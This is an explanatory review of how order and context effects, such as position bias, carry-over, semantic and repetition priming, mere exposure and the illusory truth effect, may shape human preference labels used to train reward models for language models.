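# Order and context effects on human preference judgements used as training data

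## How preference judgements become training data

Order and context effects are shifts in a judgement caused by its surroundings, such as what the person judged a moment earlier, what else is on the screen, or how long the session has lasted. Psychologists have studied them for decades. They matter for AI because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on people's judgements of which response is better. People make these judgements in sessions, one item after another, and if the surroundings shift a judgement, the training data includes that shift.

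This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the responses are *raters*. A *preference label* is a record that a rater judged one response better than another, or gave a response a certain score.

### From the rater's screen to the language model

Suppose a language model writes two responses to a prompt asking for an explanation of the tides that a ten-year-old could follow. Response A is short and compares the sea to water in a tilted basin. Response B is longer and more exact. A rater reads both and clicks on A. The resulting record may contain only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues list limited information about raters, including identifiers, among the gaps in existing datasets. Without a rater identifier and a timestamp, nobody can later work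 out what the rater had read just before this comparison.

Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The language model then writes new responses to other prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads most of these responses, but the click on A still slightly influences their scores. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels, usually using the same underlying mathematics.

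*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, divides the process into response synthesis (writing the candidates), preference evaluation (judging them) and preference instantiation (converting the judgements into the form used for training). Raters work in the second stage and can choose only among the candidates supplied by the first. One of the survey's design principles is that alignment "optimizes margins induced by data, not abstract preferences". On that view, any margin in the data affects training, even one produced by how the candidates happened to be presented.

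*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, documents each step from human judgement to training reward on a small scale. For each training prompt, two to six raters (median two) judged a pair of reference responses. One version of the method trains a reward model on these judgements, then scores new responses without them. Another gives a language model the judgements on a prompt and has it score new responses to that prompt. Both versions compare every pair in a group of new responses on a scale from −2 to +2, and a response's reward is its average margin over the rest of the group. Because a typical prompt has only two raters, there is only one other judgement to offset an unusual one.

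### The Bradley-Terry model and what it leaves out

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73; a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training estimates the difference from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the difference that makes their choices most probable is very close to 1. Each label moves the difference in proportion to how improbable the label was under the current scores, so labels that go against those scores move it most. At a difference of 1, a vote for A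 raises it with a weight of 0.27, and a vote for B lowers it with a weight of 0.73.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain where the Bradley-Terry model comes from. They assume that each option has an underlying value to the rater, who perceives it with random noise and picks whichever option seems best. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its value, which gives the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options.

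The formula implicitly assumes that a judgement depends only on the prompt, the responses and noise. It has no term for the previous item, a response's position on the screen, or the time a rater has spent in the session. Suppose that A's true score is one point higher than B's, but A always comes first and raters favour the response they read first by the equivalent of half a point. They will then choose A in 82 per cent of cases instead of 73, and a reward model fitted to those choices will estimate the difference at 1.5 points. The extra half-point comes from the screen layout, but the fitting procedure can only attribute it to the text.

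Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this family of models also satisfies Luce's axiom of choice, which assumes that adding more options doesn't change the odds between two existing ones. If raters are also offered a response C that scores 1, the same as B, A's share of choices falls from 73 to 58 per cent, but raters should still choose A 2.7 times as often as B. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that people are that consistent.

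Researchers have adjusted the model to allow for human error. One adjustment multiplies the score difference by a "rationality coefficient"; a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the 73 per cent in the example to 62. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that the rater follows the formula nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random, which gives 71 per cent. Both adjustments account for imprecision but not for a bias in a particular direction caused by what came before. Collecting more labels does not reduce such a bias unless the design makes it act in both directions.

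### What a rating session looks like

Many sessions begin with instructions on what counts as helpful, what to do when both responses are wrong, and how to use the scale. These may include worked examples, which are sample responses with the verdict a rater should reach. The rater then works through a queue of prompts, each with two or more responses, and chooses between the responses, ranks them or scores them one by one.

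Quality checks usually compare raters' choices with someone else's. Kaufmann and colleagues collect the figures from several well-known projects. In early work by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers picked the same best response out of four about 60 per cent of the time, but agreed with their paid raters only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Chance agreement would be 25 per cent. To improve agreement, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and stayed in contact with them. On a different task, comparing summaries, their researchers agreed with raters 77 per cent of the time and with one another 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers, and their raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

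So perhaps a quarter of such labels could have gone the other way with a different rater. It is impossible to tell from an agreement figure how much of that is due to taste, carelessness or context. The figure can even be misleading, because context can raise agreement by biasing all the raters in the same direction. For example, if every rater sees the same excellent response just before the same mediocre one, they may all rate the mediocre one lower than they otherwise would.

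Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, an unusually well-documented dataset, in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. After a survey, 1,396 of them went on to talk with language models. The researchers asked each rater to hold six conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each further turn for the rater to score in the same way. The dataset holds 68,371 scored responses, about 49 per person. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good because they wanted the raters' own views.

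PRISM's design includes two measures to limit order effects. The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from raters, both to prevent anchoring, in which an earlier number influences a later estimate, and to keep scores in one conversation from depending on scores in another. PRISM also instructed the models to stay within 50 words, partly to reduce rater fatigue. Raters can still remember earlier responses, however, even without seeing the numbers. Their first scores also determine which model supplies the rest of the conversation, so what they see later depends partly on what they judged earlier, and the two are hard to separate.

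A more recent collection is closer to piecework. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 raters in July and August 2026, an average of roughly 86 each, to compare human accuracy with that of AI. They also used some of the judgements to train routers, programs that decide whether to rely on the human or the AI answer to an item. They did not use them as preference labels for a reward model, but the sessions resemble those that produce such labels. Raters answered one item at a time, reported their confidence on a five-point scale and received $15 for an estimated hour. At least three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

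One part of the collection consisted of 800 choices between two responses, drawn from a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation. Shi and colleagues randomised the positions of the two responses in each choice. The platform ordered the items by giving priority to those with the fewest ratings so far and breaking ties at random. Many of the pairs came from the same conversations, so raters sometimes saw related items. The researchers state that they did not estimate order effects separately.

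### Five places where order and context can enter

A *position effect* is a shift in preference judgements caused by whether a response appears first or second, or on the left or right. Randomising positions, as Shi and colleagues did, stops this effect from favouring one model or style across the dataset, but position may still influence individual labels.

A *choice-set effect* is a change in the preference between A and B caused by showing another response alongside them. For example, if a rater is choosing between a concise answer and a detailed one, adding a third that is twice as long as the detailed one may make the detailed one look like the sensible middle option. Luce's axiom rules out such effects, but they could occur in PRISM's opening turn, which shows up to four responses on one screen.

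Judgements can also be subject to a *carry-over effect*, a shift in the judgement of one item caused by the items or judgements before it. *Assimilation* moves the judgement towards the preceding item, as when a diner praises an ordinary main course because the pleasure of a superb starter has not worn off. *Contrast* moves it away, as when an adequate flat seems cramped to someone who has just viewed a mansion. A strong response could therefore raise or lower the score of the next one. If strong responses raise some scores and lower others, the average shift across a dataset can be near zero even though many individual labels have moved.

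Whether a carry-over effect reaches the label also depends on the form of the label. Suppose an outstanding item leaves a rater ten points harsher on a hundred-point slider. The stored scores for both responses to the next prompt are then ten points too low, but the difference between them is unchanged, so a choice of the better one would come out the same. Pairwise choices are therefore partly protected, but this protection fails when the earlier item changes what the rater cares about. For example, a rater who has just read three pages of padding values brevity more, so the shorter response in the next pair gains on the longer one.

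*Session drift* is a gradual change in a rater's judgements from practice, tiredness or a changing standard. It is separate from the effect of what earlier items contained. Kaufmann and colleagues, drawing on research into how people answer long series of preference questions, point to familiarity with the task, preferences that change as the person forms them, and varying effort. These need not all do harm. A rater in the fortieth minute may understand the task better than in the fourth but read less carefully, and a plain comparison of early and late labels would not separate the two effects.

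The last source of context is the examples in the instructions, which raters see before judging anything. Instructions are meant to influence judgements, but raters can also learn unintended preferences from the examples. If every example answer in the guidelines is long and neatly formatted, raters may learn to reward length and formatting along with accuracy. Raters on a project typically all read the same guidelines, so adding more raters would not average out this effect.

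### Why researchers are asking now

The industry still uses human raters. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses people it calls AI trainers to help test and improve its results. Developers also generate feedback automatically by having a language model apply written rules, so human context effects reach only part of the training data directly. But Shi and colleagues observe that human raters face longer and more complex outputs with each generation of models, and they list the limits of human thought under time pressure as one source of error that training passes on.

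The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, treats the quality of these judgements as a research problem. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the institute and Harvard University, argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people would prefer, depends on human judgement at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing finished systems. It also argues that the cognitive and social properties of those judgements "remain strikingly under-examined". The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision, and the first is biased and context-sensitive judgement. The others are plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of checking work that exceeds the checker's expertise. Long sessions also involve the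 problem of limited attention and throughput.

Calling a context effect a bias assumes that there is a correct answer and that the rater has missed it. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, makes this assumption openly, supposing that outputs have a quality which someone could in principle know, even if the rater cannot see it at once. This is reasonable for code that either runs or crashes, but less obviously so for a poem or for advice about a quarrel. *Rational Choice in Context*, by Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, points out that the classical rules of rational choice treat people who change their minds with the context as inconsistent, but only by assuming that the information stays the same. Often it does not, because the way a choice is set up can supply subtle cues. For example, a rater who marks down response A after reading B may have learned from B that A left out a dangerous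 drug interaction. That context effect improves the judgement, whereas a preference that flips when the two responses swap sides is much harder to defend.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, considers what human feedback signals measure. It states that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, that anchoring skews their numerical estimates, and that the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial AI systems. It also acknowledges that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text. If these effects have rarely been studied in judgements of long written answers, their presence in preference data is an inference from other tasks. The strength of that inference depends on how closely those tasks resemble comparing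 two written responses.

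## Laboratory experiments on semantic and repetition priming

Priming is a carry-over effect in which encountering one stimulus changes how quickly or accurately a person processes a later one. In *semantic priming*, people process a stimulus faster or more accurately after one related in meaning. For example, they recognise "doctor" more easily after "nurse". In *repetition priming*, they process a stimulus faster or more accurately because they have encountered it before. Both could operate in a rating session, because two responses to the same prompt are bound to share a topic and many words. Whether they could alter a preference label depends on how large they are, how long they last and what they change.

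### The lexical decision task

Much of the evidence on semantic priming comes from the lexical decision task, in which a person decides as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. *The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013) used a typical modern version. Each trial begins with a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second, followed by a word in capitals, the *prime*, for 150 milliseconds (ms). The person just reads the prime. After a short blank, a second string, the *target*, appears in lower case. It is either a word, such as "table", or a pronounceable nonword, such as "tafle". The person presses one key for "word" and another for "nonword", and the computer records how long the answer took. The next trial starts a second and a half later.

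Researchers calculate priming by subtraction. If people take 690 ms on average to accept "table" after the unrelated prime "watch", and 660 ms after the related prime "chair", the priming effect is 30 ms. Different people see the same target after different primes, so the effects of the target's length and familiarity cancel out.

The classic experiment, reported by Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, used a slightly different arrangement, with two strings shown at once. Twelve high-school students took part, one at a time. On each trial, the student saw the word READY, then an empty box for one second, then the two strings, one above the other. The student pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise, and immediately learned whether the answer was right. Students began with $3 and lost money for slow responses and for errors.

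Of the 96 test trials, 24 showed pairs of commonly associated words, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. Another 24 showed words from such pairs in new combinations, such as BREAD and DOCTOR. The students took an average of 855 ms to say "yes" to associated pairs and 940 ms to unassociated ones, a difference of 85 ms. The difference was more than 30 ms for 11 of the 12 students. They also made slightly fewer errors on associated pairs (6.3 against 8.7 per cent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

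In a second experiment, 12 other students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords) or of different kinds. They responded 117 ms faster on average when the two words were associated than when they were not (1,055 versus 1,172 ms), and they made fewer errors (2.4 versus 8.7 per cent).

Neither task required the students to think about what the words meant, yet they performed differently when the words were related in meaning. When one string was a word and the other a nonword, students said "no" faster if the nonword was on top (904 ms) than if it was underneath (1,087 ms). Meyer and Schvaneveldt inferred that people usually judged the top string first and stopped there if it was a nonword. If so, the 85 ms is a carry-over effect from the top word to the bottom one within a single display.

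### Why a related word helps

Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested two mechanisms. Retrieving a word from memory might excite other words stored nearby. Alternatively, memory might work like a magnetic tape, which takes longer to read when the next piece of information is further along. They could not tell from their data which was right, though the tape model better explained why students in the second experiment answered "different" 68 ms faster when the word was above the nonword.

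Psychologists have since developed the first idea into the theory of *spreading activation*, in which memory is a network of concepts joined by links of varying strength. Reading "cat" activates the concept of a cat, and some of that activation spreads to "dog" and "pet". If "dog" appears a moment later, it is already partly active and needs less input to be recognised. The process is fast and involuntary, and the activation soon fades. Rojewska (2026) summarises the theory alongside its two main rivals in *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University.

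A second possibility is *expectancy*. A person who reads "cat" may deliberately think of words likely to follow, such as "dog", "pet" or "milk", and will respond faster if one of them appears. Generating these guesses takes time and effort.

*Semantic matching* happens only after the target has appeared. The person checks whether the target relates to the prime and uses the answer as a clue. This helps in a lexical decision task because a nonword has no meaning that could relate to the prime. In the design that Hutchison and colleagues used, half the targets were nonwords, and half of the real-word targets followed a related prime. Out of 100 targets, 50 would be nonwords, 25 related words and 25 unrelated words. If someone notices no relation, the probability that the target is a nonword is therefore two in three instead of one in two.

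Neely (1977) separated automatic from strategic priming by giving participants expectations that sometimes contradicted the prime's meaning. They were to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime BODY, but a bird after BIRD. The target appeared 250 to 2,000 ms after the start of the prime, and a row of Xs served as a neutral prime for comparison.

At 250 ms, BODY sped up responses to body parts such as "arm", even though participants were not expecting them, and did not affect responses to "door". At 2,000 ms, participants responded faster to "door" and slower to "arm" than they did after the row of Xs. BIRD sped up responses to bird names at both short and long intervals, because participants expected bird names and this matched the word's established meaning.

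The automatic process follows existing associations, works within a quarter of a second, and does not slow the person down when the target is unrelated. The strategic process can follow an arbitrary instruction, but it needs more time, and a wrong guess slows the person down. Raters who read whole responses have plenty of time to form expectations about the queue, so if earlier responses influence them, those expectations may matter at least as much as any automatic activation of related words. This is an inference from the timing, since Neely's participants were recognising words rather than evaluating them.

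### How large semantic priming is

Hutchison and colleagues built the Semantic Priming Project database partly because small experiments with hand-picked words often give results that do not generalise. They tested 768 people at four American universities on 1,661 target words. The lexical decision task was done by 512 people, and the other 256 did a naming task, in which they read each target aloud. Everyone worked through the whole list in two sessions on different days.

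Related pairs were either strongly or less strongly associated. In a *first associate* pair, the target is the most common answer when people see the prime and say the first word that comes to mind. In an *other associate* pair, it is a less common answer. The target appeared either 200 or 1,200 ms after the prime first appeared. The priming effects below are differences between average response times.

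| Type of prime and interval | Lexical decision | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| First associate, 200 ms | 29 ms | 9 ms |
| Other associate, 200 ms | 19 ms | 3 ms |
| First associate, 1,200 ms | 21 ms | 9 ms |
| Other associate, 1,200 ms | 15 ms | 4 ms |

The largest of these effects, 29 ms, is about 4 per cent of the 687 ms that people took after an unrelated prime. The related prime also lowered their error rate from 5.0 to 3.3 per cent. Priming was much smaller in the naming task. Semantic matching is one possible explanation, because knowing that two words are related helps a person decide that the target is a word but doesn't help them pronounce it. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and people were well over 100 ms faster at naming to begin with, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of matching alone.

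Priming in lexical decision was smaller at an interval of 1,200 ms than at 200 ms, even though the longer interval should have given people more time to benefit from expectancy. Any strategies people used did not offset the decline.

These effects are also far smaller than the 85 ms that Meyer and Schvaneveldt found. Their students could see both words at once and had to judge both before answering, so responses were slower and priming could shorten them more. Their estimate was also less precise because they tested only 12 students. When the first word has just left the screen, 15 to 30 ms is a better estimate.

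A still larger study, Semantic Priming Across Many Languages (Rojewska, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), extends the evidence beyond English, with data from 25,163 people in 19 languages. It used 1,000 English target words and their translations in a *continuous* lexical decision task, in which people judge every string in a stream, primes included. Nothing on the screen indicates which words belong together, so people have less reason to guess the next word or look back at the last one. This version of the task most resembles a rater's queue, where every item needs a judgement and any relation to the previous item is incidental.

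Rojewska analyses the English and Polish data in standardised units, rescaling each person's response times by that person's own average and spread. This stops slow responders from dominating the results, but the effects do not translate directly into milliseconds. *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects* (Heyman, Bruninx and colleagues, 2018) reports effects in milliseconds from a smaller Dutch experiment, which also discouraged strategies by using a 200 ms interval and making only a quarter of the word pairs related. The average effect was 15 ms in one session and 12 ms in another four weeks later.

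### How reliable it is for a single pair of words

Priming effects measured for individual word pairs vary widely around the average for hundreds of words. In the Semantic Priming Project, at the short interval, people recognised the target "abandon" 46 ms faster after the related prime "disown" than after the unrelated prime "provision". But they recognised it 61 ms slower after "maroon", also a related prime, than after the unrelated prime "cure". "Maroon" probably does not make "abandon" harder to recognise. Only about 32 people saw each combination, and different people saw different ones, so a few slow responders in one group can produce a difference of this size.

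Heyman and colleagues measured how much of the variation between pairs is real using *reliability*, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If some pairs consistently produce more priming than others, the pairs with large effects in one half of the data should also have large effects in the other half, and the correlation should be close to 1. If the differences are noise, it should be close to 0.

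Forty people completed both sessions, judging 134 critical targets after related and unrelated primes. When the researchers repeatedly divided the participants into random halves, using only the first block of the first session, the average reliability was 0.04. Between the two sessions, it was 0.29 for one list of pairs and 0.14 for the other. Only two of the 40 participants had an individual correlation between sessions that differed significantly from zero, the number expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Reliability in the Semantic Priming Project was little better, ranging from 0.08 to 0.35 depending on the condition.

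The main remedy is more people. Heyman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tan and Yap with 240 participants and found a reliability of 0.70. When they drew random groups of 40 from the same data, it fell to 0.28. A standard formula gives the number of people needed to raise reliability from an initial value r₀, obtained with n₀ people, to a target value r:

n = n₀ × r(1 − r₀) / [r₀(1 − r)]

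Starting from 0.28 with 40 people, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 410 people, and 0.95 would take nearly 2,000.

The multilingual study broadly fits this pattern. Rojewska reports a reliability of 0.72 for the English data, from 5,122 people, and 0.52 for the Polish data, from 1,188. With samples of that size, differences in priming between word pairs become somewhat predictable. Priming tended to be stronger in both languages when the two words occur in similar contexts in film and television subtitles, and so probably have related meanings.

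So the average priming effect is well established, but researchers can rarely estimate how much a particular word helped a particular person with the next one. Correcting preference labels for priming item by item would be difficult for the same reason. A rater usually judges an item once, after one predecessor, and two or three raters per item provide far too few repetitions for such estimates.

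### Repetition priming and the effect of lag

Raters usually judge related items more than a fifth of a second apart, so it matters how priming changes with *lag*, the number of items or the time between a stimulus and the later one it may affect. Semantic priming fades quickly. In the Semantic Priming Project, an extra second of blank screen between the two words reduced it from 29 to 21 ms for first associates and from 19 to 15 ms for other associates. Intervening words reduce it more, and in lexical decision a single unrelated word often removes most of the effect.

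Under all three explanations, semantic priming should weaken when an unrelated word comes between the prime and the target. Activation fades, and each new word activates a different part of the network. A person who was expecting "dog" has no reason to keep expecting it after "window" appears. Someone who compares each target with the word before it will now compare it with "window".

Repetition priming lasts much longer than semantic priming. It survives many intervening items, and psychologists have found it after delays of hours or days. They disagree about why it lasts. On the *abstractionist* view, recognising a word makes a lasting change to its entry in memory, so the entry is easier to find next time. On the *episodic* view, the person stores a memory of the particular occasion, which may include the decision they made, and seeing the word again brings that memory back. On both views,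 the lasting record is of the word the person saw, so a related word benefits less. For example, reading "nurse" leaves a lasting trace of "nurse" but activates "doctor" only briefly.

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied repetition priming in 15 language models and ran matching experiments with people. In the first human experiment, 40 native English speakers classified words as living or nonliving. Each of ten target words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The average response time fell from 648 ms at the first appearance to 539 ms at the fourth, and accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 per cent. Response times fell more for rarer words (131 ms) than for common ones (87 ms).

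The gain in speed shrank as the lag increased. The decline was close to a power law, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Lag had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because people were already making few errors. Repetition did not slow people down at any lag.

The 109 ms improvement probably overstates the effect of repetition. Ren and Wang report no response times for a comparison set of unrepeated words, so part of the gain may come from practice at the task. The Dutch experiment gives an idea of how large that part could be. When Heyman and colleagues' participants saw the same words again four weeks later, they responded about 70 ms faster in both the related and the unrelated conditions, although this experiment also doesn't separate memory for the words from practice. Practice does not easily explain the effect of lag, however, because people gained less at longer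 lags, even though the additional trials in between gave them more practice.

Each word had the same correct answer every time, so a person who saw "tiger" again could also have remembered answering "living". The earlier item would still have affected the response, but through memory of the decision rather than easier recognition of the word. This matters for preference labels because a rater who sees a response a second time might also repeat an earlier verdict.

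The second human experiment measured what people wrote as well as how fast they responded. Another 38 people read complete sentences and later filled in blanks in different sentences. For example, a participant might read that a man was trained in how to fight and then, after 1, 3 or 7 other trials, complete a sentence about Zach, who was afraid of injury and "backed out of the" blank. Many words would fit, including the target word, "fight". People who had not read the earlier sentence produced the target word 11.2 per cent of the time. One earlier exposure raised this to 28.4 per cent, and three raised it to 41.7 per cent. The effect weakened as the number of trials in between increased, but after seven trials people still produced the target 19.8 per cent of the time.

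This result is the closest in Ren and Wang to a rater's situation, because there was no single correct answer and earlier reading changed the content of participants' responses. However, participants were finding a word to fill a gap, not judging whether "fight" was a better ending than "race".

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, became more confident in the correct category when a word was repeated, regardless of the lag. In instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, the gain was generally smaller and tended to shrink with lag. In two of the eight instruct models, repetition lowered confidence in the correct answer. In people, the benefit depended on lag, as in most instruct models, but repetition never slowed their responses, just as it never lowered confidence in base models. Only the shape of the effects is comparable, because the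 researchers measured response times in people and probabilities in models.

### From faster recognition to preference

Lexical decision and the living-or-nonliving task both have correct answers, and researchers score them by speed and accuracy. A preference label usually records only which response the rater chose, not how quickly or accurately. If a rater recognises "tide" 20 ms sooner because the previous item was about the sea, the time saved is trivial compared with the time it takes to read two responses.

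Priming experiments also mostly use single words or pictures, whereas raters read connected passages that are often long and repeat many words. The context within a passage may outweigh the small effect of one earlier word, but a passage also contains many more opportunities for repetition. Experiments on isolated words cannot show which of these matters more.

Even if priming makes responses easier to read, it could change a pairwise label only by helping one response more than the other, for instance because only one reuses the wording of an earlier item. The rater would also have to treat ease of reading as a sign of quality. Lexical decision experiments do not test whether people do this, which is a question for separate research on whether familiarity makes people like a stimulus more or believe a statement more readily.

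## Experiments on whether earlier stimuli change liking, belief and evaluation

Psychologists have also tested whether an earlier stimulus changes what people think of a later one. In some experiments, people encounter the same stimulus again and report how much they like or believe it. In others, they judge something new, which is closer to what a rater does when working through a queue. Some of the effects appear in almost every laboratory that tests for them, but one famous effect nearly disappeared when many laboratories repeated the experiment together.

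### Mere exposure

The *mere exposure effect* is an increase in liking for a stimulus caused simply by having encountered it before. The best-known experiments on it are in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). In one of them, 72 people took part individually in what they believed was a study of pronouncing foreign words. The experimenter showed them invented seven-letter words for about two seconds at a time, read each word aloud and asked the participant to repeat it. Each word appeared 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The experimenter then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked participants to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. Participants also rated two words they had not seen before.

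Different participants saw the same word a different number of times, so a word's pleasant sound could not by itself explain the result. All 12 words received better ratings after 5 or more exposures than after 2 or fewer.

Words become easier to pronounce with practice, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with made-up characters resembling Chinese ones, which participants only looked at. Ratings rose with exposure for 11 of the 12 characters. In a third experiment, participants saw yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each one. Ratings rose with exposure for 9 of the 12 men.

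The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words up to ten times. If someone has already met a word a thousand times, ten more encounters add 1 per cent. Most words in a language model's response are already this familiar to the rater. Repetition could do more to raise ratings of an unusual phrase or layout, although Zajonc did not test connected text.

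Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, reproduced the effect online with 100 American adults, using Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking was −0.28 for stimuli participants had not seen before, 0.05 after three exposures and 0.30 after nine. The difference between no exposures and nine was 0.58 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

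In a later experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven showed some participants stimuli 1, 3 or 9 times and others 9, 18 or 27 times. People liked a stimulus they had seen nine times more when it was the most frequent in its set than when it was the least frequent. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. They argue that repetition increases liking largely because frequent stimuli stand out from the rest. If that also holds for text, a stock opening used in every response would give no response an advantage.

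Liking also stops rising eventually. Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles, relating the number of exposures to liking and other ratings, and found that the mere exposure effect follows an inverted U. The simplest curve of this kind is

liking after n exposures = a + bn − cn²

where a is the liking for a new stimulus, b is the initial gain per exposure and c determines how quickly the gain wears off. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c). If b were 0.10 and c were 0.002, it would peak at 25 exposures and be back where it started after 50. The inverted U appeared for visual stimuli but not for sounds. A rater who has read the same turn of phrase in dozens of responses could therefore be past the peak and tired of it.

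The mere-exposure effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, hoped to use it to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents in advance. They ran four online experiments, each with 92 to 96 people. Participants saw faces between one and seven times, judged whether each was male or female, filled in a questionnaire and then rated how much they would like each person.

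Repetition had no detectable effect on how younger or older adults rated the faces. In each experiment, the data were more than 16 times as probable if repetition had no effect as they were if it had one. Participants did rate younger faces higher than older ones, so the procedure could detect a preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that faces may be a special case because people may be reluctant to call one stranger more likable than another.

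### The illusory truth effect

Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher and colleagues (1977) asked people to judge how valid a set of true and false statements were, then tested them again two and four weeks later with a mixture of old and new statements. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, even when they were false.

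Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguish two ways of measuring the truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. Across 51 studies, ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 standard deviations between its first and second appearance, and repeated statements were rated about 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same test.

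A much larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. The average effect was 0.57 before correcting for this (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Supplementary Information*) and 0.37 after. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will exceed a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

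The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see or hear a statement. It was 0.47 when they simply read or heard it and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged its truth straight away, the effect fell to 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. A rater who checks each response for accuracy is doing something similar, so 0.10 may be the better estimate for that rater. But a rater who is thinking mainly about tone or length may be more like the people doing an unrelated task. Judging truth seems to reduce the effect only temporarily, since Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which this benefit had disappeared after about two days.

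The illusory truth effect, unlike semantic priming, can persist when the two encounters are far apart. The effect size was 0.46 in immediate tests, 0.33 later the same day and 0.25 after more than a week. The effect also occurs when the wording changes. It was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetitions, but only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases, and the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for other features of the studies. Two responses to the same prompt often make the same claim in different words, so the claim is already familiar when a rater reads the second response.

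Repetition raised perceived truth less for news headlines (0.17), and lowered it when people had received a cue that a statement was false, such as corrective feedback (−0.18). General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. If raters respond the same way, guidelines warning that some responses contain errors would do little to stop repeated claims from seeming truer.

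Differences in design accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) presents an open collection of trial-by-trial data from 59 studies and 12,249 participants to help researchers investigate the remaining variation.

Preference judgements often involve opinions as well as facts. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, note that about 55 articles cite an experiment by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that repetition also makes opinions seem truer, even though its key test fell just short of statistical significance. They ran three experiments with 552 people in total. Repetition raised truth ratings for facts, falsehoods and opinions when participants had first sorted the statements by topic. It did not detectably raise ratings for statements that participants had first identified as opinions,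 and among these, repeated opinions on general subjects even seemed less true than new ones.

### Processing fluency as a common cause

Many psychologists attribute both effects to *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person perceives or understands a stimulus. Repetition makes a stimulus easier to process. The person notices the ease but not its source, and takes it as a sign that the stimulus is pleasant or the statement is true.

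If this is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it more believable. Riesthuis and Woods describe a study by Reber and Schwarz in which people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read. People also seem to learn whether to treat ease as a sign of truth. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, repetition made statements seem less true. Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to associate ease with truth, because people tend to hear the correct version of a fact more often than any particular mistake.

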